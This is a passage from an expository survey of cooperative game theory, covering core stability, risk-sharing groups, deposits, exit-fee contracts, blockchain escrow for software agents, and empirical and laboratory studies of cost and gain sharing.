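The centre can lose money when it needs several agents at once. Suppose it gains 10 only if two tasks are completed, and each task has just one agent that can do it, at a cost of 3. The joint gain of 4 depends on both agents, so a contract of this kind pays each of them its cost plus the full 4, or 7. The centre then pays 14 in total for something worth 10.

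If honesty only has to be each agent's best choice when the others are honest too, the first three properties are possible in every case. If the centre can also check the agents' costs afterwards, all four are possible, and the centre can keep almost the whole gain.

These mechanisms suit a large customer dealing with many contractors better than a few small firms with no common authority, because the centre must be able to collect money from an agent that has just failed, and the agents must not mind risk. In the example, agent 2 has a one-in-ten chance of losing 8 (its cost of 5 plus the penalty of 3), and a small owner might well refuse to take that risk.

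### Learning the values from past cases

When nobody knows what every group could earn, past records can fill some of the gaps. Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, consider a central authority that has seen a random sample of coalitions $C_1, \dots, C_m$ and their values. It finds the cheapest payments that would satisfy those coalitions:

$$\min_x \sum_{i \in N} x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in C_j} x_i \ge v(C_j) \ \text{ for } j = 1, \dots, m.$$

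The resulting payments are probably approximately stable, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, a new coalition drawn at random from the same distribution has at most an ε chance of wanting to leave. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem, although the number of coalitions grows exponentially. The method works even for games whose values would take exponentially many samples to learn. If the core is non-empty, the payments total at most v(N), because the authority imposes only some of the core's conditions and no others.

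Suppose the records show what each parcel firm can make alone and what A can make with B or with C, but contain nothing on B and C as a pair. One solution pays A 70 of the 90 and the others nothing. Even if B and C got the remaining 20, they could make 40 by leaving together. The method treats this as a small risk because that pair has never formed. But past coalitions are a poor guide to future ones when the new division changes which firms have reason to leave. B and C may never have had a reason to work together before, and these payments give them one.

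Later work deals with values that vary at random. In *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games*, Pantazis, Fele and colleagues (2023) let each agent keep private samples. They derive guarantees that divisions in the core will remain stable under conditions the agents have not yet seen. When the core is empty, they consider a relaxed version that includes nearby divisions.

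*Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games* (2024) looks for a division that is stable for the average values when the agents observe only the results of the coalitions they try. It proves that no method can find one for every game from a finite number of samples. For example, if the three parcel firms together make exactly 80 on average, the only stable division is (40, 30, 10), and even a tiny error in estimating the averages would miss it. The paper therefore turns to strictly convex games, where an agent always adds more to a larger group and the core is large enough to allow for small errors.

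### How caution can hold a group together

A group that can't predict what it would earn by leaving may stay because the risk is too high. In Kóczy's *The risk-based core for cooperative games with uncertainty* (2019), a group compares what it has with a weighted average of what it might get by leaving, and cautious groups put more weight on bad results.

Kóczy's example is three people assembling a wardrobe. All three together always earn 3. A pair earns 3 with probability 90%, 1 with probability 5% and 0 with probability 5%. If pairs judge their prospects by the average of the worst 25% of cases, leaving is worth

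$$\frac{0 \times 5 + 1 \times 5 + 3 \times 15}{25} = 2.$$

The only stable division is then 1 each. If they look at the worst 30% instead, leaving is worth about 2.17 and no division is stable. If they look at only the worst 10%, leaving is worth 0.5 and many divisions are stable. Kóczy proves that, in general, more cautious agents never have a smaller core.

The same approach can handle a group's uncertainty about how outsiders will regroup if it leaves. The group can treat each possible regrouping as a state with its own probability. An extremely cautious group counts only what it could be sure of getting whatever the outsiders did, which is one of Aumann's interpretations of what a coalition can achieve.

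In Kóczy's definition, however, agents compare a risky departure with a payoff they already know, so caution can only discourage them from leaving. When the existing agreement is risky, caution can also lead a group to leave. In Habis and Herings's three-agent example, two agents abandon a plan that gives each of them 10 or 130, because together they can get 70 each for certain.

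## What keeps a promise when no one enforces it

The two agents that run on sun and wind would both like to share equally, but if they will never meet again, the lucky agent gains by keeping everything. Sharing can become the better choice for that agent if it expects to meet the other again, or if it would lose money by breaking its word.

### Meeting again tomorrow

Suppose that each day one of two agents, with equal odds, has a good day and earns 1, while the other earns 0. Each agent's utility is the square root of its income. Equal sharing gives each agent 0.5 every day, for a utility of 0.707. Working alone gives an average utility of 0.5, so sharing gains each agent an average of 0.207 per day. An agent that keeps everything on its good day gets a utility of 1 instead of 0.707, so the temptation to break the promise is 0.293.

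Suppose the agents never share again after one of them breaks the promise. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is below 1 if the agent is impatient or if there may be no next round. The lucky agent keeps its promise if

$$0.293 \;\le\; 0.207\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \dots) \;=\; 0.207\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which requires δ to be at least 0.586. For agents that are patient but may lose touch, this means at least a 58.6% chance each day of meeting again the next.

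Agents that give less weight to the future can still share part of their income:

| Weight on the next round | Most a lucky agent will hand over | Certainty equivalent for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 0.586 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a weight of 0.5, the agents already get almost the full benefit of sharing.

The calculation assumes that an agent that breaks its promise stays alone for good. If it can find a new partner after one day, it loses at most 0.207 and gains 0.293, so it will break its promise however patient it is. With a weight of 0.9, two days alone would deter it. Parcel firms in one city can't easily replace a partner, but a software agent may be able to do so in seconds. The old partner may also forgive the agent, since both would gain by sharing again, and an agent that expects forgiveness has little to fear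 from breaking its promise.

Repetition can also hold the parcel firms to their fixed contract for (42, 33, 15). On a fair day, A and B gain 10 by leaving C, but afterwards they average 70 together without C, compared with 75 under the contract. If they care only about average income, they stay as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Firms that deal with each other every day should easily meet that condition. But C earns nothing alone and would probably take them back, even on terms worse for C. If A and B expect that, the contract is much weaker than this calculation implies.

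Two agents that rely on repeated interaction to keep their promises need no enforcer, planner or coordinator. But they must be able to see each other's income, because otherwise a lucky agent could claim to have earned little.

### Leavers who insure one another

An agent that leaves alone gives up all its insurance, but agents that leave together can go on insuring one another. Suppose four agents each earn 1 or 0 with equal odds, independently of the others, and share everything equally. Each gets an average utility of 0.669. In a group of three it would get 0.648, in a pair 0.604, and alone 0.5. The strongest temptation for a group of a given size comes when its members are the only lucky agents:

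| Who leaves | Gain for each now | Loss for each in every later round | Weight on the next round needed to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lucky agent | 0.500 | 0.169 | 0.747 |
| Two lucky agents | 0.293 | 0.066 | 0.817 |
| Three lucky agents | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.862 |

As a group grows, each member gains less by leaving, but the losses it would suffer later shrink even faster. If the agents put a weight of 0.8 on the next round, no agent will leave alone, but two lucky ones will leave together. Their threat to leave is credible because a pair that shares equally stays together at any weight of 0.739 or more.

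Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, studied this problem for villagers who help one another through bad times without written contracts. Earlier work considered only individuals leaving on their own. By that test, if a group of some size can hold together, any larger group can too, so the whole village should share its risks.

Genicot and Ray count a group as stable only if it has a scheme of payments that no lucky subgroup wants to break. A subgroup's threat counts only if the subgroup would itself be stable, as in the weak sequential core. They prove that, for given incomes and a given weight on the future, stable groups can't exceed a certain size.

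The argument starts from the fact that each new member adds less insurance than the one before. Once a stable subgroup is large enough to provide nearly all the possible insurance, its members gain almost nothing from a larger group, so when they are lucky they will make only tiny payments to the others. A very large group almost always contains enough lucky members to form such a subgroup, so its payments are nearly always tiny and it insures hardly anyone. The members would then do better in the subgroup, so the large group can't be stable.

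In one example, ten people each earn 3 with 40% probability and 2 otherwise, and they give the next round a weight of 0.83 relative to the current one. If only individuals could leave, all ten could stay together and get 85% of the benefit of full sharing. When groups can leave too, no group of more than three is stable. Genicot and Ray expect three groups of three and one person alone, which gives an average of 34% of the benefit. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the threat of groups leaving also removed much of the benefit in the other cases they calculated.

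More risk can reduce the amount of insurance. In one example, the gap between good and bad incomes widened for a community of three while the average stayed the same. When the gap was small, no group was stable. As it grew, the group of three became stable first, and then pairs did too. With a still larger gap, pairs became so attractive that the group of three broke up, but it became stable again when the gap grew further.

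Unequal payments from lucky members can help a larger group stay together. In one case where equal payments allow only pairs, a group of three can stay together if a random draw decides which of two lucky members pays 0.33 and which pays 0.13. The member who pays 0.13 doesn't want to leave as part of a pair, and the member who pays 0.33 doesn't want to leave alone. Group size is still limited, even with such schemes and with payments that depend on past behaviour. A coordinator must also run the draw, unless the agents have another source of random numbers they all trust.

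Bold and Broer later applied the idea to rural communities. In their VoxEU column, they report that the model predicts much smaller groups when households choose their own partners.

Genicot and Ray's limit applies when the weight on the future stays fixed and the group grows. Results are more encouraging when the group stays fixed and its members become more patient. Predtetchinski (2007), in *The Strong Sequential Core for Stationary Cooperative Games*, considers games that repeat forever while the state changes randomly. He proves that the strong sequential core is non-empty if the game in every state meets a version of the balancing condition, the game in at least one state meets a stronger version, and δ is close enough to 1. Predtetchinski, Herings and Peters (2004), in *The strong sequential core in a dynamic exchange economy*, had found the same for agents that exchange goods and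 give enough weight to the future.

In a single round, by contrast, the strong sequential core is usually empty if agents have only money to exchange and few enforceable contracts. Equal sharing is in the repeated version of this core once δ reaches 0.586 with sun and wind, or 0.862 with the four agents.

A group's potential earnings after leaving may also depend on how much its members earned before. In *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (Lehrer and Scarsini, 2012), firms in a consortium use part of their income to maintain their equipment. A well-paid firm is more productive in the next period, so paying it to stay may improve its prospects outside the consortium later. However, each firm also produces more when the consortium has more members, and a group that leaves loses some of this benefit. Lehrer and Scarsini assume that groups can split but never merge again, so firms that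 leave can't look for new partners.

### Money put down in advance

A deposit lets an agent make a believable promise even if it will never meet its partner again. Suppose two agents, one relying on sun and the other on wind, each give a deposit D to someone they both trust before they know the weather. An agent that has a good day and refuses to share loses its deposit to its partner and ends up with 1. If it shares, it gets its deposit back and ends up with 0.5 plus D. So it shares if D is at least 0.5.

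Neither agent knows who will be lucky, so both have to pay the deposit. The two deposits total 1, which is all the agents will earn between them that day. The arrangement raises each agent's certainty equivalent from 0.25 to 0.50, so it is worthwhile as long as tying up the money costs each agent less than 0.25 per round, or half the deposit. A day's interest is far less than that, but an agent without savings or credit can't pay the deposit.

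A smaller deposit also helps. If it is 0.3, the lucky agent forfeits it rather than pay the promised 0.5, and the partner receives 0.3. Each agent's certainty equivalent is then 0.48, so 60% of the capital provides about nine-tenths of the benefit.

Deposits also deter groups from leaving together, because each member that leaves loses its own deposit. But sharing in larger groups requires larger deposits. If only one of the four agents is lucky, it owes the others a total of 0.75, so each agent has to deposit 0.75 to guarantee equal sharing. This ties up 3 in total, while the four together earn only 2 on an average day.

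The parcel firms need much less capital relative to the income they share. A and B gain only 10 by leaving C on a fair day, so deposits totalling 10 are enough to hold them to the fixed contract. C then gets its steady 15 on a day when the three firms make 90. The deposits can be smaller here because A and B would also lose the extra value C adds by leaving. With sun and wind, working together adds no income, so the deposit has to cover the whole payment.

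An agent can also build up a deposit through its work if the others hold back part of its pay until later. Parilina's *Strongly Subgame-Consistent Core in Stochastic Games* gives a method for spreading payments from a core division over the stages of a game that depends on chance. The method is meant to keep the agreement consistent with the core as the game unfolds.

A deposit has the same effect as the enforceable contracts in the model by Predtechenskiy and colleagues, but it still needs an enforcer. Whoever holds the money doesn't have to chase anyone for payment, but does have to decide who broke the agreement. The deposit doesn't work if the holder can't tell which agent had a good day.

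### A price for leaving

An agreement can avoid this difficulty by letting an agent leave for any reason if it pays a fee. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, studied such contracts for software that negotiates on behalf of different owners. A leveled-commitment contract sets out the work, its price and the fee each side must pay to leave. A very high fee makes the contract binding, while a fee of zero lets either side leave freely.

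Sandholm and Lesser compare contracts that either side can leave by paying a fee with contracts that list what each side must do in every possible state. Such a list can become enormous, and it may depend on events that only one side can observe. With an exit fee, neither side has to prove that its situation has changed.

In their example, a customer needs a job done and may later find another contractor at a price between 0 and 100. The contractor may later find another job that pays between 0 and 110. All prices within each range are equally likely, so the customer expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the contractor expects to earn 55. No binding contract suits both, because the customer wants to pay at most 50 and the contractor wants at least 55.

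A contract that either side can leave for a fee does suit both. Suppose the price is 52.5, and the customer can leave by paying 30 and the contractor by paying 20. Each learns only its own outside offer, and the contractor decides first. The customer leaves if it finds a price below 22.5, because that price plus the fee is less than 52.5. The customer's average cost is about 45.8, and the contractor's average income is about 61.7. Both do better than they would by waiting for outside offers.

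The contractor leaves only for a job that pays more than 87, although any job that pays more than 72.5 would seem worth leaving for. It waits because, if it stays, there is a 22.5% chance that the customer will leave. The contractor would then be free without paying 20, and would receive 30.

This caution wastes value. If the contractor has an outside offer of 80 and the customer can find someone else for 40, they would be 40 better off in total if they separated, but neither leaves. An exit can also reduce the total. If the contractor leaves for a job that pays 90, the customer may have to pay someone else 100. Even so, Sandholm and Lesser prove that, under fairly general conditions, any binding contract can be replaced by one with exit fees that gives both sides a higher average payoff.

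Both sides need a reasonable idea of each other's prospects. Mistaken beliefs can make a contract look good to both sides when it is bad for one of them. Automated agents could also get stuck in endless negotiation by repeatedly leaving contracts and signing new ones. Sandholm and Lesser suggest raising the exit fees over time to prevent this.

When the two sides decide at the same time, each would like to see the other's decision first. A coordinator could collect the decisions, but Sandholm and Lesser also describe a way to do without one. Each agent sends its decision encrypted and reveals the key only after receiving the other's encrypted message. No planner is needed either, because each agent decides from its own offers. But they assume that an agent that leaves will pay its fee. Agents that don't trust each other would still need a court or a deposit to ensure payment.

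### Programs that hold the money

A computer program can hold a deposit and pay it out by fixed rules. Some software agents can use a blockchain for this, a shared record that many computers maintain together. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for such programs on the blockchain Ethereum. It is a draft from February 2026 for jobs in which one agent pays another:

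1. The client chooses a provider, an evaluator and a deadline. Once the client and the provider agree on a price, the client pays that amount into the program.
2. The provider does the work elsewhere and submits a reference to it, such as a hash, which is a short digital fingerprint of a file.
3. The evaluator accepts or rejects the work. The program then pays the provider or refunds the client.
4. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can make the program refund the client.

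The program can check whether the money is there, whether each instruction came from the right account, and whether the deadline has passed. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the provider submitted it, but the evaluator has to judge whether a translation is accurate or a parcel arrived undamaged.

The outcome then depends on the evaluator. The standard lets the client take this role, so the client could receive good work, reject it and get its money back. An independent evaluator could side with either party, or it could fail to respond, and then the provider would go unpaid. The basic protocol doesn't require a deposit from the evaluator or the provider. A provider that does nothing therefore loses only its fee, while the client gets its money back but not the work it needed.

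The draft lets developers add further rules through separate programs. In one example, a provider exchanges one digital currency for another and must deposit the new currency before it can submit the job. The program can check that the client will get the right amount because the result is itself a payment on the blockchain, unlike the results of most shared tasks.

The evaluator can also be a program. It could check a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about a computation is true without revealing all the data behind it. The proof could show that an agent followed a given procedure, but not that the procedure produced a good delivery plan. For the agents with sun and wind, a program could read an agreed weather report and release deposits accordingly. The report would show that the day was sunny, but not whether the solar panels were working.

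CryptoSlate says the central question for such systems is who judges the work. It reports that no standard has yet been settled for using cryptographic proofs or secure hardware to answer it.

The one-job format of *ERC-8183* is another limitation. In the discussion of the proposal, one participant notes that some financial work needs two linked jobs, one to open an investment position and another to close it later. Agents that promise to help each other on different days have a similar problem, because their agreement covers many jobs and the payments depend on what happened before.

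Other protocols deal with payment and identity. According to RNWY, a website that publishes trust scores for agents, Coinbase's x402 protocol lets software pay for each request to an online service without opening an account. Such a payment shows that money changed hands, but not whether the service was any good.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registers for agents that belong to different organisations. They record who an agent is, what its clients say about it and whether independent validators have checked its work (Singh, 2026). The standard was still marked as a draft, although RNWY says the registers have been in use on Ethereum since January 2026.

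Such records could make repeated dealings discourage promise-breaking even among strangers. In the two-agent example with a weight of 0.9, other agents would only have to refuse to share with a promise-breaker for two days. But they would have to believe the complaint, even though a client can lie and an owner can have its own agents praise one another. They would also have to recognise the promise-breaker if its owner registered it under a new name. Treating every newcomer with suspicion would help, but honest newcomers would also have to wait for partners or pay larger deposits.

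None of these protocols needs a planner. The blockchain replaces a coordinator by keeping the accounts and putting the messages in order, and it replaces a court when it moves money already in the program. But the evaluator still decides who gets the money, and someone outside the blockchain has to act if an agent owes more than it deposited.

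## What has been measured in shared transport, energy and laboratory bargaining

Most of the evidence from real owners concerns timber transport and electricity bills, and nearly all of it consists of calculations from past records. Researchers work out what each group could have saved and check which ways of sharing the saving would have given nobody a reason to leave. The owners have seldom used the results. Laboratory experiments partly make up for this, because the participants bargain for money.

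### Eight forest companies in Sweden

Skogforsk, the Forest Research Institute of Sweden, analysed a month of timber transport by eight companies in the south of the country, from 898 supply points to 101 destinations. Frisk, Göthe-Lundgren and colleagues (2010) report in *Cost allocation in collaborative forest transportation* that better planning within each company would save about 5%, and collaboration would raise the saving to about 14%. The companies could therefore achieve roughly a third of the saving without collaborating.

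Jörnsten, Rönnqvist and Göthe Lundgren, in *Cost Allocation to Achieve Collaborative Transportation Solutions*, compare several ways to divide the cost of a joint plan that is 8.6% cheaper than the best separate plans:

| Rule | Smallest and largest saving for a company | In the core? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of timber volume | 0.2% and 19.9% | No |
| Shapley value | 5.1% and 15.8% | Yes |
| Nucleolus | 3.4% and 14.0% | Yes |
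| Shadow prices | −1.8% and 15.6% | No |
| Equal profit method | 6.7% and 8.8% | Yes |

Sharing costs by volume is the simplest rule, and company 5 fares worst under it. It moves more than a quarter of the timber but saves only 0.2%, while company 6 saves 19.9%, because company 5's timber costs about a fifth less per unit to move. When every company pays the same charge per unit of volume, those with cheap routes subsidize those with expensive ones.

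The equal profit method picks the division in the core that keeps the companies' percentage savings as close together as possible. Under it, seven companies save 8.8% and company 1 saves 6.7%. Giving all eight the same 8.6% must lie outside the core, since the method would otherwise have chosen it. Moving only about 2% of the total saving from company 1 to the others is enough to make the division stable. Jörnsten and colleagues also found the method easy for planners and managers to understand and accept.

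Under shadow prices, company 5 would pay 1.8% more than it would alone. This is odd, because Owen's theorem guarantees a stable division for the edge servers, and the prices should work the same way here. The companies' data or the calculation must depart from the theorem's model somewhere.

Five of the companies were making plans to coordinate. But Basso and colleagues report that the full scheme never started, and that a trial among three companies ended when they lost their neutral partner. A stable division was available, so the lack of one can't explain the failure. Audy (2007), who studied eight forest companies, argues that willingness to collaborate depends closely on having one or more companies lead the coalition. A leader may be altruistic or opportunistic, so relying on one raises some of the same worries as relying on a central planner.

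Later freight research offers many more rules than examples of their use. The survey by Rönnqvist and Guajardo covers simple proportional rules and rules from game theory, and firms mostly use the simple ones. *Stable and Fair Benefit Allocation in Mixed-Energy Truck Platooning* (2025) proves that its payment rule is in the core for lorries that save energy by driving in a close line. Every lorry except the leader saves energy, so with identical lorries the game has the same form as the shared sorting depot, and even an equal split is stable. *Dynamic Less-Than-Truckload Transportation Planning in Hyperconnected Hub Networks with Multi-Carrier Operations* (2025) cites earlier work that found a lack of effective collaboration between logistics providers in practice.

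### A Danish electricity supplier

Electricity provides better tests because meters record what everyone did each hour. In *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation*, Eriksen and Kazempour (2026) studied 19 consumers using data from the Danish supplier Reel for all of 2024. Each consumer has a contract for a fixed share of a solar plant's output. A supplier like Reel buys any extra electricity they need and sells any they have left over, and it must commit to an amount the day before. If a forecast error worsens the grid's shortage or surplus, the supplier pays a penalty. When one consumer uses more than expected and another uses less, their errors partly cancel.

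Pooling the 19 consumers cut these penalties by 10%, to €179,981, a saving of about €20,000. If the supplier divided the cost at a flat rate per unit of consumption, one group of consumers would pay €32,486 more than if it left the pool. The flat rate would therefore shift more money between consumers than pooling saves. Some consumers would pay over twice what they would pay alone. The largest consumer would benefit most. It uses more electricity than all the others combined and often determines whether the pool has a shortage or a surplus.

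Giving everyone the same percentage saving, which almost worked for the Swedish companies, would fail here too. Some smaller groups could cut their members' separate costs by more than 20%, so a 10% saving would give them a reason to leave.

A stable rule exists, and it needs only one price per hour. Suppose the grid is short of power and each missing megawatt-hour costs €10. Consumer 1 is short by 3 MWh, consumer 2 is short by 1, and consumer 3 has 2 to spare. Alone they would pay €30, €10 and nothing. Together they are short by 2 and pay €20. The rule charges the first two €30 and €10 and pays the third €20. A group that left would still pay €10 for each megawatt-hour it was short but would receive nothing for a surplus, so no group can gain by leaving. In hours when the pool's error helps the grid, the price is zero.

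The core is therefore never empty in this setting. The Shapley value, the nucleolus and the Gately point, a rule that balances what a consumer would lose by leaving against what the others would lose, were also stable on the 2024 data. But under the Shapley value, one group gained only €3.20 over the year by staying. Even the nucleolus, which maximises the smallest such gain, raised that minimum only to €14.60. The limit apparently comes from one consumer whose membership saves about €29 a year, which it must share with everyone else, so it has almost no financial reason to stay.

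Eriksen and Kazempour also tried charging each consumer only what it adds to the pool's cost. No group would want to leave, but the supplier would be €10,995 short. In the study, the supplier makes all the forecasts, so the consumers have nothing to misreport and the supplier holds all the information.

The pooling business in this case is real, but the rules were compared only by calculation on past data. Eriksen and Kazempour suggest that a supplier could combine a flat charge with an individual one, which would make bills more predictable but leave some consumers partly subsidizing others.

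### Ten households in Amsterdam

González-Rueda, Núñez Lugilde and colleagues (2026), in *A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities*, applied similar ideas to ten households that trade electricity with one another, using one day of data. The households commit a day ahead to how much they will supply or take, and a community manager then settles the differences between the promised and actual amounts. The paper proves that this game always has a core.

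The rules can disagree sharply, as they did in one hour of the day. Household 2 supplied 1.84 units less than it had promised, and household 7 took 2.33 units less than it had agreed to take. Buying a unit from the grid cost 10.95, and selling one earned 4.45. If the two households settled together, 1.84 of the units household 7 didn't take would cover household 2's shortfall. They would gain about 11.96 by not selling those units to the grid and buying the same amount back.

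| Rule | Gain for household 2 | Gain for household 7 | Gain for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 10.58 | 10.58 |
| Shapley value | 7.27 | 4.43 | 11.70 |
| Nucleolus | 11.97 | 0 | 11.97 |

Under the first two rules, the pair would do better by leaving. The proportional rule values trades inside the community at an agreed price. In this hour that price equalled the price of buying from the grid, so households that were short gained nothing from their neighbours' electricity. The nucleolus gives those households nearly all the gain, because households with a surplus were competing to cover a smaller shortage, like two identical checkers competing for one job.

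Whenever some households were over their commitments and others under, the Shapley value was outside the core. Across all possible groups in these periods, a group could have done better on its own in about 20% of cases under the Shapley value, 32% under the proportional rule and none under the nucleolus. However, the nucleolus gave a household a gain in only 30% of cases, compared with 71% under the proportional rule and nearly 100% under the Shapley value. A household that seldom sees a benefit on its bill may feel little loyalty to the community, even if it could not do better by leaving.

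The difference in time scale may partly explain why the Shapley value was stable in Denmark but unstable in Amsterdam. The Danish test added up results over a whole year, so a group that would gain by leaving in some hours could lose more in others. The Amsterdam test checked each period separately. The parcel firms' fixed contract was also stable on average but not on every day. Since the Amsterdam households are bound to the community for the current day, they probably care more about the total over several months than about any single hour.

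The nucleolus depends on the period it covers. Household 7's charge was about 154 when the nucleolus was calculated once for the whole day, compared with 143 when the hourly amounts were added. Both totals are stable for the day as a whole, so the community must still choose how often to settle.

The number of coalitions becomes an obstacle here too as communities grow. *Least cores in energy community games* (2025) concludes that valuing every coalition is infeasible even for a medium-sized community, and looks for ways to skip many of them. The single-price rule in the Danish study avoids this problem because it needs only the pool's own imbalance and the price.

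### People bargaining in games with a known core

Laboratory experiments can test whether people find the core when nobody calculates it for them. In *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining* (Shinoda and Funaki, 2025), 360 students in Japan bargained in groups of three, for a total of 1,200 bargains. Three players together could always earn 120 points, a single player earned nothing, and the amount a pair could earn varied. Players had five minutes, during which anyone could propose a group and a division at any time, and everyone saw the offers. A deal was final once all the members of the proposed group had accepted.

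All three players reached an agreement in 285 of the 600 bargains that had a core and in 82 of the 600 that didn't. In 185 of the 285 agreements the division was in the core, so the players reached the core in 31% of the bargains where one existed. The result depended heavily on the values of the pairs, each set of which came up in 120 bargains:

| A and B, A and C, B and C can earn | All three agreed | Division in the core |
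|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 70 | 26 | No core exists |
| 100, 90, 50 | 31 | 1 |
| 100, 90, 30 | 31 | 6 |
| 90, 70, 50 | 63 | 37 |
| 90, 70, 30 | 51 | 32 |
| 70, 50, 30 | 109 | 109 |

The equal split of 40 each is in the core only in the last game, where 69 of the 109 agreements were exactly that split. In the other four games with a core, the players reached the core in 76 of 480 bargains, or 16%. People may be finding divisions that look fair and happen to be stable, at least as much as they are finding the core.

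The difference between games with and without a core needs careful interpretation, because in four of the five games without one, A and B could earn the full 120 by themselves, so leaving out C wasted nothing. In the fifth, shown in the first row of the table, all three players agreed almost as often as in the next two games, although both of those have a core. The core is a single division in the first of those two games and relatively small in the second. The size of the core seems to have mattered more than whether it existed.

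The players also overlooked some of their options. C often feared being left out and offered A a large share to form a pair. In 145 of these deals, B and C would both have done better by forming their own pair and splitting its value equally. Players seldom tried this pair, the weakest of the three, even though they could see every offer. The core's assumption that every group will notice a chance to gain was too strong even in a game with only three possible pairs.

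People tend to settle quickly even when no core exists, although bargaining could in theory cycle without settling, as it did for the parcel firms. In *Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2021), three players could share 300 points or any two could share 260. Over 86% of 720 bargains ended with a pair, and only one ended without an agreement. An equal split was the most common division, and both pairs and equal splits became more frequent as the players gained experience. Each pair shared 40 fewer points than the full group could have.

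Concern for the person left out seems to have affected how often two players made an agreement without the third. In one version, the person left out received nothing, and 78% of agreements were between two players. In another, everyone received an extra 100 points regardless of the outcome, which shouldn't matter in theory, but the share rose to 95%. Funaki and colleagues suggest that players felt less guilty about excluding someone who still got paid.

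The deals in both experiments were final, which may explain why the excluded player couldn't break them up. But Tremewan and Vanberg (2015), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, found that pairs were also common when agreements could change. Their groups of three received payments at regular intervals only while a majority agreed on how to divide them, and the most frequent agreement was an equal split between two players.

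The bargaining procedure also affects how much value people waste. In *An experimental Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024), looser bargaining led to full cooperation more often and wasted less value than strict procedures designed to produce the Shapley value. Allowing players to chat had a similar effect in Shinoda and Funaki's experiment, especially when the same people stayed together.

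They also compare their results with an earlier experiment by John Nash and colleagues that used the same values. In that experiment, the players voted for one of themselves to divide the money, and nearly all groups achieved full cooperation. The players also stayed in the same groups and roles throughout, so a selfish divider could expect retaliation. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a temporary central authority from the effect of possible retaliation.

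### Who calculated, coordinated and enforced

The studies differ in how much they left to the participants:

| Case | Who worked out the division | Who ran the process | What held people to it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish forest companies | Researchers | A neutral research organisation, during the trial | Nothing stopped a company from withdrawing | Calculation on real data, then a short trial |
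| Danish consumers | Researchers, for a supplier to apply | The supplier | The supplier's contracts and bills | Real pooling, with sharing rules tested on past data |
| Amsterdam households | Researchers, for a community manager to apply | The community manager | A contract for the current day | Simulation on real data |
| Shinoda and Funaki; Funaki and colleagues | The players | The experiment's software | Accepted offers were final | Laboratory bargaining |
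| Tremewan and Vanberg | The players | The experimenters | Payments stopped without a majority | Laboratory bargaining |

None of these cases left all three jobs to the participants. In the energy studies, a supplier or manager did nearly everything. The laboratory players worked out their own divisions but relied on the experimenters to run the bargaining and pay them. The Swedish companies that kept swapping timber in pairs came closest to working without a central authority, but they saved less.
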